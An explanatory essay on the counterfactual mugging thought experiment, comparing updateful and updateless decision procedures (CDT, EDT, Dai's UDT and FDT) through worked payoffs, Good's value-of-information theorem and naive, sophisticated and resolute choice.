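# Counterfactual mugging: updateless and updateful choice, and guaranteed versus expected gains

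## What is counterfactual mugging, and what do people disagree about?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcomes. Vladimir Nesov posed it in March 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong. A being named Omega, which can predict what people would do, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. The question is whether to pay.

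On tails Omega asks everyone, payers and refusers alike. Its prediction affects the money only on heads. At least one early reader thought the story contradicted itself, because he meant to refuse and supposed that Omega must have predicted he would pay. But Omega announces no prediction when it asks, and a refusal on tails proves nobody wrong. The payoffs for the two kinds of person, in the two branches (the two ways the coin could land, with all that follows from each), are these:

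| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Someone who would refuse on tails | $0 | $0 |

You know that Omega is honest, so you needn't worry about being conned. Nesov also ruled out the easy reasons for paying. You heard about the game only after the coin had landed, so you had no chance to commit beforehand. The deal also happens only once. When a commenter said he would pay if there were going to be more rounds, since the $100 would then be an investment, the reply was that Omega leaves the galaxy as soon as the transaction is over, and Nesov added this in a postscript.

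The same postscript stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all of the worlds described by the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some world, so a reader might pay for the sake of another self, just as real, who saw heads and collected the $10,000. Nesov's stipulation means that almost no version of you gets the money. One reader objected that such a coin isn't fair. Others replied that fairness here describes what you know about the coin, so the probability of one half measures your ignorance before Omega spoke. They added that whether a remote digit of pi is odd or even would serve just as well, provided that neither you nor Omega had worked it out in advance.

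### The two calculations

An act is what you do in one situation, after you have made your observation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) defines a policy as a rule that assigns an act to every observation you might make. In Nesov's problem, you have a choice only when Omega asks you to pay, so the policies to compare are paying on tails and refusing on tails. Your prior is the set of probabilities you held before the observation, in this case one half for each side of the coin. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values to you of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Nesov measures value in dollars.

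By the prior, the sums come out as follows:

- Paying: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refusing: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

If you do the same calculation after Omega has told you the coin landed tails, tails has probability 1 and heads has probability 0, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Both calculations are arithmetically correct and differ only in the probabilities they use. The puzzle is which probabilities should determine whether you pay the $100.

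Decision theorists call a procedure updateful if it revises its probabilities in light of everything the agent has observed and values acts by the revised probabilities. An updateless procedure values whole policies by the prior probabilities, then has the agent do whatever the best policy assigns to what it has observed. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which represents decision problems as causal diagrams, adds that switching from acts to policies is not enough to make an agent pay. Suppose you compare the policy of paying on tails with the policy of refusing on tails, but treat tails as certain because you have seen it. Paying then scores −$100 and refusing scores $0, so you refuse, just as you would if you compared acts. To get the expected $4,950, you have to choose among policies and also evaluate them without updating on your observation.

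The two standard theories, as usually stated, are both updateful. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your performing it, which takes into account what the act indicates as well as what it causes. They lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle that Nesov cites through the LessWrong essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. In it, Omega sets out a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, which contains a million dollars if Omega has predicted that you will take only the opaque box and nothing otherwise. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, since the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. A follower of EDT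 takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it is full.

Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging. Handing over $100 has no good effects, and it isn't good news either, because you already know the coin landed tails. Nesov said in the comments that he had designed the puzzle so that the right decision, as he understood it, would look like losing. He was replying to a reader who reasoned about Newcomb's problem by pretending that his choice changed the contents of the boxes. Pretending this gives the reader a better outcome to aim for in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't help in counterfactual mugging, because paying gives you the worse of the two outcomes you can still choose between.

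### How much depends on the numbers

Very little, as far as the sum before the toss goes. Write *h* for the prior probability of heads, *a* for the chance that Omega correctly foresees that a payer will pay, and *b* for the chance that it mistakes a refuser for a payer. On heads a payer collects $10,000 × *a* on average and a refuser $10,000 × *b*. On tails the payer loses $100. Paying is therefore the better policy whenever

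*h* × 10,000 × (*a* − *b*) > (1 − *h*) × 100.

With a perfect predictor (*a* = 1, *b* = 0), this reduces to *h* > 1/101, so paying has the higher expected value even if the prior probability of heads is only 1%. With a fair coin, it reduces to *a* − *b* > 0.01, so Omega must be more than one percentage point more likely to reward a payer than a refuser. If Omega is equally accurate about payers and refusers, the threshold is an accuracy of 50.5%. At exactly that accuracy, the payer expects 0.5 × $5,050 − $50 = $2,475 and the refuser expects 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475.

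Two commenters under Nesov's post gave different thresholds because they were considering different problems under different assumptions. One calculated 50.5% for a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes in the ratio of 100 to 1. The other said that paying in counterfactual mugging breaks even if there is a 1% chance that Omega is both right and trustworthy. This lower figure assumes that an Omega who isn't both pays nobody, so a refuser never profits from a mistake and *b* is zero in the formula.

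Other versions favor paying by an even wider margin. In *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”*, a 2018 blog post, God asks for $5 and the possible prize is $1,000,000. With those stakes and a perfect predictor, paying has positive expected value if the winning side of the coin had a prior probability above about 1 in 200,000. Measuring the outcomes in utility instead of dollars also changes little. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post of July 2009, writes the condition for paying as 0.5 × U(−$100) + 0.5 × U(+$10,000) > 0, where U is the value you place on a change in your wealth. The inequality fails only for someone to whom losing $100 matters at least as much as gaining $10,000.

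So the predictor could be far from infallible. One of Nesov's commenters proposed trying the game on his friends and guessed that 59% of them would hand over the money, but when asked later, he said he had never tried it.

Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, whatever the coin's bias and however accurate the predictor. People who disagree about whether to pay can still agree on every number in the problem.

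### Versions without Omega

The same structure also arises in less fanciful settings, where nobody has to explain a deal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at working out how Alice thinks, then states his probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws Low and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, so when she draws High he says 1 and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents whichever card she draws. Drawing Low corresponds to tails, because Alice is in effect asked to give up 25 cents for the sake of a High card that she knows she didn't draw.

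Nesov wasn't the first to think of a case like this. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a similar one in an account of his talks with Josh von Korff, a physics graduate student at Berkeley. *Timeline of decision theory* dates that account to 30 May 2007, almost two years before Nesov's post. It attributes a comment quoting the account under Nesov's post to Carl Shulman, and dates the comment to June 2013. Shulman wrote that von Korff “reinvents” counterfactual mugging, but by these dates von Korff's version came first. In von Korff's story, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller can give a beggar a penny or not. A god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny to a beggar that day.

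Von Korff's rule was to plan all your future decisions now so as to maximise your expected utility now, and then to stick to the plan. Under this rule, the traveller gives the penny. Easwaran thought this very odd behaviour for someone standing in front of a beggar, though he granted that it seemed the best overall plan for someone who didn't yet know whom he would meet. The later dispute is about this same conflict between the best plan and what seems sensible at the moment of choice. In the Greek story, however, the meetings recur daily, so a traveller who makes a habit of giving will soon earn back what he gives. Nesov's problem has only one encounter, so the money can't be recovered that way. Nesov's post doesn't mention von Korff, and the two may well have come up with the idea independently.

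### What is agreed and what is not

Hardly anyone disputes that, if you get the chance before the toss, you should commit yourself to paying. Nesov's example of a commitment is a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if you fail to give Omega its $100. With the contract in place, paying after tails costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000, so even an updateful agent pays. A follower of CDT also has good reason to sign before the toss, since signing causes Omega to predict payment.

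The agreement assumes that Omega is the being you are likely to meet. One commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have *refused* Omega. With Nesov's stakes, a commitment to pay Omega is still worth making if the chance of meeting No-mega in Omega's place is below about 33%. Above that, it is better to be someone who would refuse. No-mega is therefore a reason to be careful about blanket commitments, but it doesn't change the $4,950 expected gain from committing in Nesov's problem, which includes only Omega.

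The dispute is over what to do if you made no commitment. Some of Nesov's first readers held that a rational agent should do whatever it would like to have committed itself to doing, so the lack of a commitment is no reason to refuse. Others answered that you make a commitment before the toss, but now you know how the coin landed, and the calculation that favors committing doesn't settle whether to pay. One commenter said he would commit if he thought about the game in advance, because the commitment has a small positive value. If Omega approached him when he had never considered the matter, he would pay only if he put the chance of another such meeting above 2%, which is roughly $100 divided by $4,950. Nesov stipulates that this chance is zero, so the commenter would refuse. Theorists call it dynamic inconsistency when an agent plans to pay and then prefers to refuse, with no change in what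 it basically wants. People disagree about whether this is a fault in the agent.

In discussing Newcomb's problem, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz grants, for the sake of argument, that ideally rational agents who knew of the game in advance would bind themselves to take one box. When the time came, he argues, they would take one box because they could no longer change their plan, not because they decided to at that point. The same distinction applies to counterfactual mugging. If Schwarz is right, the fact that it is sensible to sign Nesov's contract is no evidence that it is rational to choose to pay without one.

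The case raises two questions that people often argue about as if they were one. The more general question is whether an agent should evaluate individual acts using all its information, or whole policies from a standpoint before the information came in. The other is whether an average gain justifies a certain loss. Someone could choose by policy when the better policy leaves them better off however things turn out, and still keep the $100 here, because paying is better only on average and they are in the branch where it loses money.

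## Why does an agent that uses its information refuse to pay?

Suppose you follow CDT and Omega has just told you that the coin landed tails. You compare the effects of paying and refusing. Paying would make you $100 poorer and wouldn't change how the coin landed or any prediction Omega has already made, so you refuse.

If you follow EDT, you weight each outcome by its probability given the act and everything you have observed. Once you have seen tails, heads has probability 0, so paying scores 0 × $10,000 + 1 × (−$100) = −$100, and you refuse. Paying would still be evidence that you are a person who pays, and so that heads would have brought you $10,000, but you know the coin didn't land heads. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, taking one box is good news about money you may actually receive, because you haven't seen inside the opaque box.

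In the notation of *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, a CDT agent maximises E[U | do(act), observations] and an EDT agent maximises E[U | act, observations]. The "do" means treating the act as if someone had set it from outside, so it gives no evidence about its causes, such as the disposition that Omega examined. Both formulas condition on the observations, so once the agent has seen tails, both give −$100 for paying.

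EDT and CDT can disagree when you are slightly unsure how the coin landed. Suppose you only glimpsed it, think there is still a chance *p* that it landed heads, and must tell Omega now whether you will pay if it is tails. For a follower of EDT facing a perfect predictor, agreeing has an expected value of *p* × $10,000 − (1 − *p*) × $100, so it is better than refusing whenever *p* is above 1/101. A follower of CDT refuses as long as tails is possible, because Omega has already made its prediction, so agreeing adds nothing to the prize on heads and costs $100 on tails. A follower of EDT therefore refuses in the original problem because they have seen tails, while a follower of CDT refuses because the prediction has already been made.

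Both verdicts assume that you are sure you aren't a simulation. Omega might make its prediction by simulating you in detail, telling the simulation that the coin landed tails, and watching what it does. LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of CDT and EDT can end up paying if they think they may be the simulation. Suppose Omega runs the simulation only if the coin lands heads, you give probability *q* to being the simulation, and you care about the real person's money as your own. Paying then causes a gain of $10,000 with probability *q* and a loss of $100 otherwise, so it is worth it if *q* is above 1/101. If you take it as known that the coin landed tails, as you are meant to in Nesov's problem, *q* is zero.

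### When the best acts make up the best policy

The agent refuses because it follows a sound habit of finding out what situation it is in and then doing the best thing there. In ordinary life, this habit also gives the best policy.

Take an umbrella and a weather forecast. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance that costs you 2 units of utility, and getting soaked costs you 10. The forecast is for rain on 40% of days. It rains on 75% of the days with a rain forecast and on 10% of the days with a dry one. After a rain forecast, leaving the umbrella at home costs 7.5 on average, so you carry it. After a dry forecast, leaving it costs 1 on average, so you leave it. There are four possible policies:

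| Policy | After a rain forecast (probability 0.4) | After a dry forecast (probability 0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | −2 | −2 | −2.0 |
| Never carry | −7.5 | −1 | −3.6 |
| Carry only after a rain forecast | −2 | −1 | −1.4 |
| Carry only after a dry forecast | −7.5 | −2 | −4.2 |

Updateful and updateless agents both follow the third policy here. The updateful agent waits for the forecast and then picks the best act, while the updateless agent compares the rows using the prior probabilities.

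The reason is general. Write *π* for a policy, *o* for an observation, and V(*o*, *π*) for what the agent can expect after observing *o* if it follows *π*. The expected utility of the policy is then a sum over the observations:

EU(*π*) = Σ P(*o*) × V(*o*, *π*)

Suppose that V(*o*, *π*) depends only on *π*(*o*), the act that the policy assigns to *o*. Each act then appears in exactly one term of the sum, so choosing the act that maximizes each term also maximizes the sum. The factor P(*o*) scales its term but doesn't change which act maximizes it. An agent that picks the best act after each observation has therefore picked the best policy.

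The argument requires that the probability of each observation not depend on the policy, and that the payoff after an observation not depend on what the policy would have you do after other observations. The umbrella case meets both conditions, because your plans don't influence the forecast, and how wet you get after a dry forecast doesn't depend on what you would have done after a rain forecast.

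### Where counterfactual mugging differs

In counterfactual mugging you choose only on tails, but the act you choose there appears in both terms:

EU(*π*) = 0.5 × V(heads, *π*(tails)) + 0.5 × V(tails, *π*(tails))

Switching from paying to refusing raises the tails term from −$50 to $0 and lowers the heads term from $5,000 to $0. An agent that has updated on tails gives the heads term zero weight, so it counts only the improvement in the tails term. Alice's card game fails the condition in the same way, because what she loses with a High card depends on what she does with a Low one.

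The problem arises because Omega's payment on heads depends on whether the agent would pay on tails. Suppose Omega instead gave everyone $10,000 on heads. Refusing would then be worth $5,000 by the prior and paying $4,950, so an updateless agent would also keep the $100.

A policy can also affect how likely an observation is. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that you will take just that box on seeing it full. An updateful agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Because it would take both, it rarely sees the million, and if the predictor is right 99% of the time, it wins $11,000 on average. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that followers of CDT and EDT would both accept a binding commitment to leave the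 $1,000 in the first box whenever the second is full, which would raise their average to $990,010.

### Free information

A well-known theorem about the value of evidence relies on the same conditions. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, if making an observation does not itself reduce utility, observing before choosing has at least as much expected utility as choosing straight away. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's challenge to explain why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. The logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

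The umbrella table already contains the idea of the proof. Without a forecast, you can only carry the umbrella every day or leave it every day, and the better of these is worth −2. With the forecast you get −1.4, so it is worth 0.6 to you. In general, let *f*(*j*, *k*) be what act *j* contributes to expected utility through the cases in which the observation has result *k*. An informed agent picks the best *j* separately for each *k*, and an uninformed agent must use one *j* throughout. Good's theorem then follows from the inequality

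Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

The two sides are equal only if some single act is best whatever the result. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income after tax. Choosing the best tax scheme for each State can't do worse than imposing one scheme on the whole country. The comparison also shows how the reasoning could fail, since this would no longer be guaranteed if incomes in Alabama depended on tax rates in Wyoming.

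Ahmed and Salow stress that Good's theorem assumes that making the observation may affect what the agent believes about the events on which the success of the acts depends, but not the events themselves. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates a violation with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment, and he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check, but lighting it used it up.

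Counterfactual mugging violates the assumption when the agent is updateful. Suppose that Omega, before making its prediction or tossing the coin, lets you choose between settling your answer now and hearing the result first. If you settle it now, you agree to pay on tails, which is worth $4,950 in expectation. If you hear the result first, you will refuse on tails, Omega will foresee this, and you will get nothing whether the coin lands heads or tails. The free information costs you the expected $4,950 because your decision to wait for it changes what Omega predicts. Skyrms notes that the proof also requires you to be certain that you will update and then choose the best act. You meet that requirement here, and the information harms you because you do. Someone who would pay regardless of the result would lose nothing by hearing it first.

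Other problems with predictors have the same effect. In Skyrms's example, the experimenter in Newcomb's problem offers you a peek into the opaque box and warns you that her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. A follower of EDT declines, because whatever he saw, he would then take both boxes, and that would be bad news about what is inside. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an online textbook, describes a version in which a predictor with 95% accuracy threatens to reveal the contents unless you pay her £100,000. To a follower of EDT, taking one box unseen is worth £950,000 and taking both is worth £51,000. Paying £100,000 to stay ignorant leaves him with £850,000 in expectation.

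Followers of CDT can have reason to avoid free information too. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a case in which you may look out of the window to see if it is raining before you choose between a black box and a white one. The weather has no effect on what the boxes contain. If a reliable predictor foresaw that you would look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she foresaw that you wouldn't, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think the two predictions equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you conclude that she foresaw it and take the black box, which by your present probabilities is worth only 50 cents.

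Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker principle, Conditionality, which says to make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. Suppose you are going to bet on heads or tails, and the question is whether it will rain. You then have four options instead of two, such as betting on heads if it rains and on tails if it doesn't. The four include the original two, since you can make the same bet in either case, so the best of the four is at least as good as the best of the two. This argument holds even if your payoff under one answer depends on what you would do under the other, as it does in counterfactual mugging. There, a machine that you programmed beforehand to hand over $100 on tails would give you the full expected gain of $4,950. Learning the answer and then choosing usually gets you the best of these options, but it doesn't in counterfactual mugging.

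The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that some people take Good's theorem as partial justification for conditionalisation, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Peter M. Brown gave a related practical argument for the rule in 1976. As Pettigrew (2012) sets it out, utility is a function of the evidence you receive, the act you choose after receiving it, and how the world is. The argument therefore assumes that your utility doesn't depend on what you would have chosen after different evidence, but in counterfactual mugging Omega makes it depend on that. Neither Good's theorem nor Brown's argument can show that refusing is right in this case. Refusing could still be right, because someone might have other reasons to act on what they know.

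### Planning to pay and then refusing

According to LessWrong, followers of CDT and EDT are both dynamically inconsistent in counterfactual mugging, because they would agree beforehand to pay and then refuse. But their preferences change at different times.

Suppose Omega makes its prediction from a detailed scan of the agent. Before the scan, a follower of CDT will commit to paying, because the commitment causes a favorable prediction. After the scan, he won't, even if nobody has seen the coin yet. He now regards the prediction as fixed, so committing would only give him a one-in-two chance of losing $100, an expected loss of $50. A follower of EDT will still commit after the scan, because she treats her decision as evidence of what the scan showed. She changes her mind only when she sees tails. Signing Nesov's contract before the toss is therefore a good idea for a follower of CDT only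 if Omega hasn't scanned him yet.

A decision tree makes the conflict easier to see. At the root, the agent decides whether to bind itself. Omega then makes its prediction and tosses the coin. If it lands heads, Omega pays out $10,000 or nothing and the game ends. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between −$100 and $0. In an ordinary decision tree, the events and choices along a path determine the payoff at its end. Here the payoff on the heads path depends on what the agent would do on the tails path, at a point it never reaches if the coin lands heads.

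Whether paying is better depends on where in the decision tree the agent evaluates its options. If it compares whole plans before the coin toss, paying on tails has an expected value $4,950 higher than refusing. If it starts from the last choice, after tails, refusing beats paying by $100, and Omega, having predicted the refusal, pays nothing on heads. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond made it a condition of rational choice that an agent's decision at any point should depend only on the part of the tree still ahead. After tails, the only remaining outcomes are −$100 and $0, so an agent that meets Hammond's condition refuses.

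### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists and philosophers first studied such conflicts in agents with unusual preferences, including agents that discount the future unevenly. In LessWrong's example, someone values $100 in one week and $200 in two weeks equally, but strongly prefers the $200 if both dates are a year later.

An agent may also abandon its plan because its preferences violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that outcomes two gambles have in common shouldn't affect the choice between them. Ahmed and Salow discuss the best-known example, the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If they plan to take the sure million and then learn that the 89% case,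 in which both options pay $1 million, hasn't come up, they may well switch to the gamble, which now gives them ten chances in eleven of $5 million. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates in the standard way never has reason to abandon its plan in an ordinary decision tree, but it does in counterfactual mugging, even though its preferences satisfy independence.

An agent whose preferences will change partway through a decision tree can choose in three standard ways. A naive chooser adopts whatever plan looks best now and assumes they will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will do at each later point and picks the best plan that they will in fact follow. The economist Robert Strotz drew this contrast in 1955, in a paper on people whose preferences change over time. *Sophisticated present bias*, a chapter of an online book on behavioral economics, explains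 that a naive and a sophisticated person with the same degree of impatience may still act differently because they reason differently about their own later choices. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then carries it out, even if another act would look better to someone who reached that point without a plan. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

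Suppose all three hear about the game before Omega makes its prediction, and a lawyer offers them Nesov's contract, with its $1,000 penalty for not paying, for a fee of $10. With a perfect predictor, they fare as follows on average:

| | No contract available | Contract available for $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to pay, refuses on tails: $0 | Sees no need for it, refuses on tails: $0 |
| Sophisticated | Expects to refuse, refuses on tails: $0 | Buys it, pays on tails: $4,940 |
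| Resolute | Pays on tails: $4,950 | Sees no need for it, pays on tails: $4,950 |

The naive chooser wrongly predicts his own choice, while Omega predicts it correctly. The sophisticated chooser also predicts her own choice correctly and would pay up to $4,950 for the contract, but without it this knowledge earns her nothing. Like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would steer toward the Sirens, she needs to be bound in advance.

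Game theorists reason the same way when they require an equilibrium to be subgame perfect, which rules out any plan that a player wouldn't carry out when the time came. LessWrong illustrates this with a woman who threatens to hunt down and beat a man if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, revenge would only make her worse off. If he expects her to see this, the threat doesn't deter him.

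The resolute chooser needs no contract, and free information no longer harms him, because hearing "tails" doesn't change what he does. Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, points out that sophisticated choosers assume what he calls separability, which is roughly that what is rational at a later point doesn't depend on how you got there or what you had planned. A resolute chooser rejects this assumption because he counts the plan itself as a reason to pay.

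In Nesov's problem, however, you first hear of the game after the coin has landed. The sophisticated chooser has had no chance to buy a contract, and the resolute chooser has no earlier plan to carry out. To pay, the resolute chooser would have to follow a plan he never made, on the grounds that he would have made it if asked before the toss.

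## How does an updateless procedure reach its choice?

When Omega asks for the $100, an updateless agent works out which policy has the highest expected utility under the prior, then takes the action that policy assigns to tails. It can do this after the coin has landed, so it doesn't need to have made a plan before the toss.

The best-known updateless procedure comes from Wei Dai, who published it on LessWrong as *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Readers later named it updateless decision theory (UDT). According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the philosopher David Gauthier had already argued for choosing whole policies in 1994, and another philosopher, Christopher Meacham, proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010.

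### Dai's first algorithm

Dai treats the agent as a program, S. Its input X contains everything the agent remembers and perceives, and it must return an output Y, which is the agent's decision. He treats the world as a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. An agent that doesn't know which world it lives in has a list of such programs, along with a utility function over the ways they might run. When S receives X, it does the following:

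1. It lists the outputs it could return.
2. For each output Y, it supposes that S returns Y on input X, and works out how each world program would then run.
3. It multiplies the utility of each possible result by the probability of that result on this supposition, and adds up the products. The prior weights of the worlds stay as they were before X arrived.
4. It returns the output with the highest total.

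The second step covers more than the effects of the decision. If the world contains another program that always gives the same output as S, then supposing that S returns Y implies that the other program returns Y too. Dai calls these the logical consequences of a choice, and Omega's prediction can be one of them. No agent can work out all the logical consequences of its choices, so Dai gives the algorithm a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to them. He leaves open how this subroutine would work.

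Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a program of a few lines. Dai's heads and tails are swapped here to match Nesov's version, in which tails costs the agent money. The agent starts with $100. On tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and deducts $100 if S returns "give $100". On heads, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". If Omega is reliable, returning "give $100" leaves the agent with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, the same as in Nesov's sum.

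The algorithm can ignore a world that never runs S on X and is logically independent of what S returns on X. It can't ignore heads, because the prize depends on what S would return on "tails", so heads stays in the sum at its original weight of one half. If Omega instead paid everyone $10,000 on heads, the algorithm could leave heads out. It still wouldn't need to raise the weight of tails to 1, since doubling every option's total doesn't change which is largest.

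### Two copies who must choose differently

Dai found a fault in the algorithm the following year and corrected it in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. He had often described his theory as finding the best function from inputs to outputs, but the algorithm as written finds the best output for the one input it has received. He had assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best function, until he found an apparent counterexample.

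Suppose there are two copies of you, one told that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must answer A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. The copies reason the same way and want the same thing, so only their numbers can lead them to different answers.

Copy 1 runs the first algorithm. It supposes that S returns A on input 1 and has to estimate what S then returns on input 2. Nothing in the problem favors either letter, so copy 1 finds the same chance of the answers differing whether it says A or B, and its two options tie. Copy 2 finds the same tie. If the algorithm breaks ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and get nothing. If each copy flips its own coin to break the tie, their answers differ half the time and each has an expected gain of $5.

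The algorithm would succeed if its mathematical intuition already predicted that copy 1 will say A and copy 2 will say B, but you would have to solve the problem yourself and write that answer into the algorithm. Copy 1 would then calculate that A earns $10 and B earns nothing, copy 2 would calculate the reverse, and both would collect the money.

Dai's correction is to set the input aside at first and compare whole policies:

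| Answer on input 1 | Answer on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie here as well, but the tie does no harm because both copies go through the same list in the same order and so choose the same policy, say the second row. Each copy then looks up its own number in that policy, so copy 1 outputs A and copy 2 outputs B.

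*UDT1.01* (2024), which reviews the theory's history, compares this to a game among versions of you in different situations, who all share the same utility function. Such a game can get stuck at a result that no player can improve by changing only their own move, although several players could improve it by changing together. Choosing the whole policy at once lets them change together.

### The corrected rule

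Dai called the corrected version UDT1.1 and the original UDT1. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives formulas for both. Write *π* for a policy, E for a complete history of how things might go, and U(E) for its utility. M(*π*, E) is the probability that E is what happens if the agent's policy is *π*. The expected utility of a policy is then

EU(*π*) = Σ M(*π*, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all the histories. The agent finds the policy *π*\* for which this is highest. When it observes *o*, it performs the act *π*\*(*o*).

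The observation *o* doesn't appear in the sum. The agent uses it only afterwards, to look up what to do. McAllister adds that an agent that remembers *π*\* never has to calculate another expected utility.

In counterfactual mugging, with a perfect predictor, four histories matter:

| History | Utility | Probability if the policy is to pay | Probability if the policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
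| Heads, and Omega gives the prize | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Heads, and Omega gives nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails, and you hand over $100 | −100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tails, and you keep your money | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The totals are again 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, so *π*\*(tails) is to pay, and the agent hands over the money when it sees tails. Dai's first algorithm also pays, because the agent makes a decision on only one input and so has no choices to coordinate.

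*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by the LessWrong contributor AlephNeil, pictures the calculation differently. It replaces Omega's prediction with a second decision of your own, which you can't tell apart from the one you make on tails. You therefore choose between "pay" and "refuse" without knowing how the coin landed. Saying "pay" brings you $10,000 on heads and costs you $100 on tails, so almost anyone would say it. AlephNeil argues that this game is equivalent to Nesov's, but his argument relies on some strong philosophical premises, including that there is no difference in principle between you and an automaton that works the same way. If you think that your choice and Omega's forecast of it are different things, you can say "pay" in this game and still refuse Omega.

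### What an updateless agent does with its observations

An updateless agent still uses what it sees, because the best policy usually assigns different acts to different observations, such as carrying an umbrella only after a forecast of rain. *UDT1.01* says that "observations are for locating yourself". The agent is updateless because it doesn't change the weights it uses to compare policies in response to what it observes.

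Suppose Omega tosses a second fair coin to set its price at either $100 or $20,000, and tells you the price when it asks you to pay. If the first coin lands heads, Omega gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid that price on tails. When the price is $100, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. When the price is $20,000, the expected value is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $20,000 = −$5,000. The best policy is to pay the low price and refuse the high one, so an updateless agent's answer depends on the price it is told.

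An updateless agent can produce the same predictions as an agent that updates. In an example from Dai's 2009 post, someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color drawn, so a confident wrong prediction lowers its score a lot.

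Take the prediction after a red first ball, and call it *q*. Half of the possible orders begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the next ball is red too. This prediction therefore contributes

½ × [4/9 × log *q* + 5/9 × log(1 − *q*)]

to the average score over all the orders. The expression is highest at *q* = 4/9, so the best policy says 4/9 after a red ball. An ordinary Bayesian says the same, having struck out all the orders that begin with white. The updateless agent has kept those orders at full weight. They make no difference, because what it says after a red ball can't affect its score when the first ball is white.

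### Functional decision theory

Under Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), you choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever anything computes it. Schwarz, who criticises the theory, describes how this works when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Even though you can see a million dollars in the second box, you compare what would be in it if FDT recommended taking one box with what would be in it if FDT recommended taking both. If FDT recommended both, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the second box empty, leaving you with about $1,000. So you take only the box with the million.

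*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* treats FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a decision rule rather than an act, and it uses a logical notion of causation, on which fixing the rule also fixes the output of anything that runs the same code. In symbols, an FDT agent maximises

E[U | do(decision rule)].

In the corresponding formula for CDT, "do" applies to the act, and the expectation is also conditional on the agent's observations. FDT does not condition on the observations, which makes it updateless.

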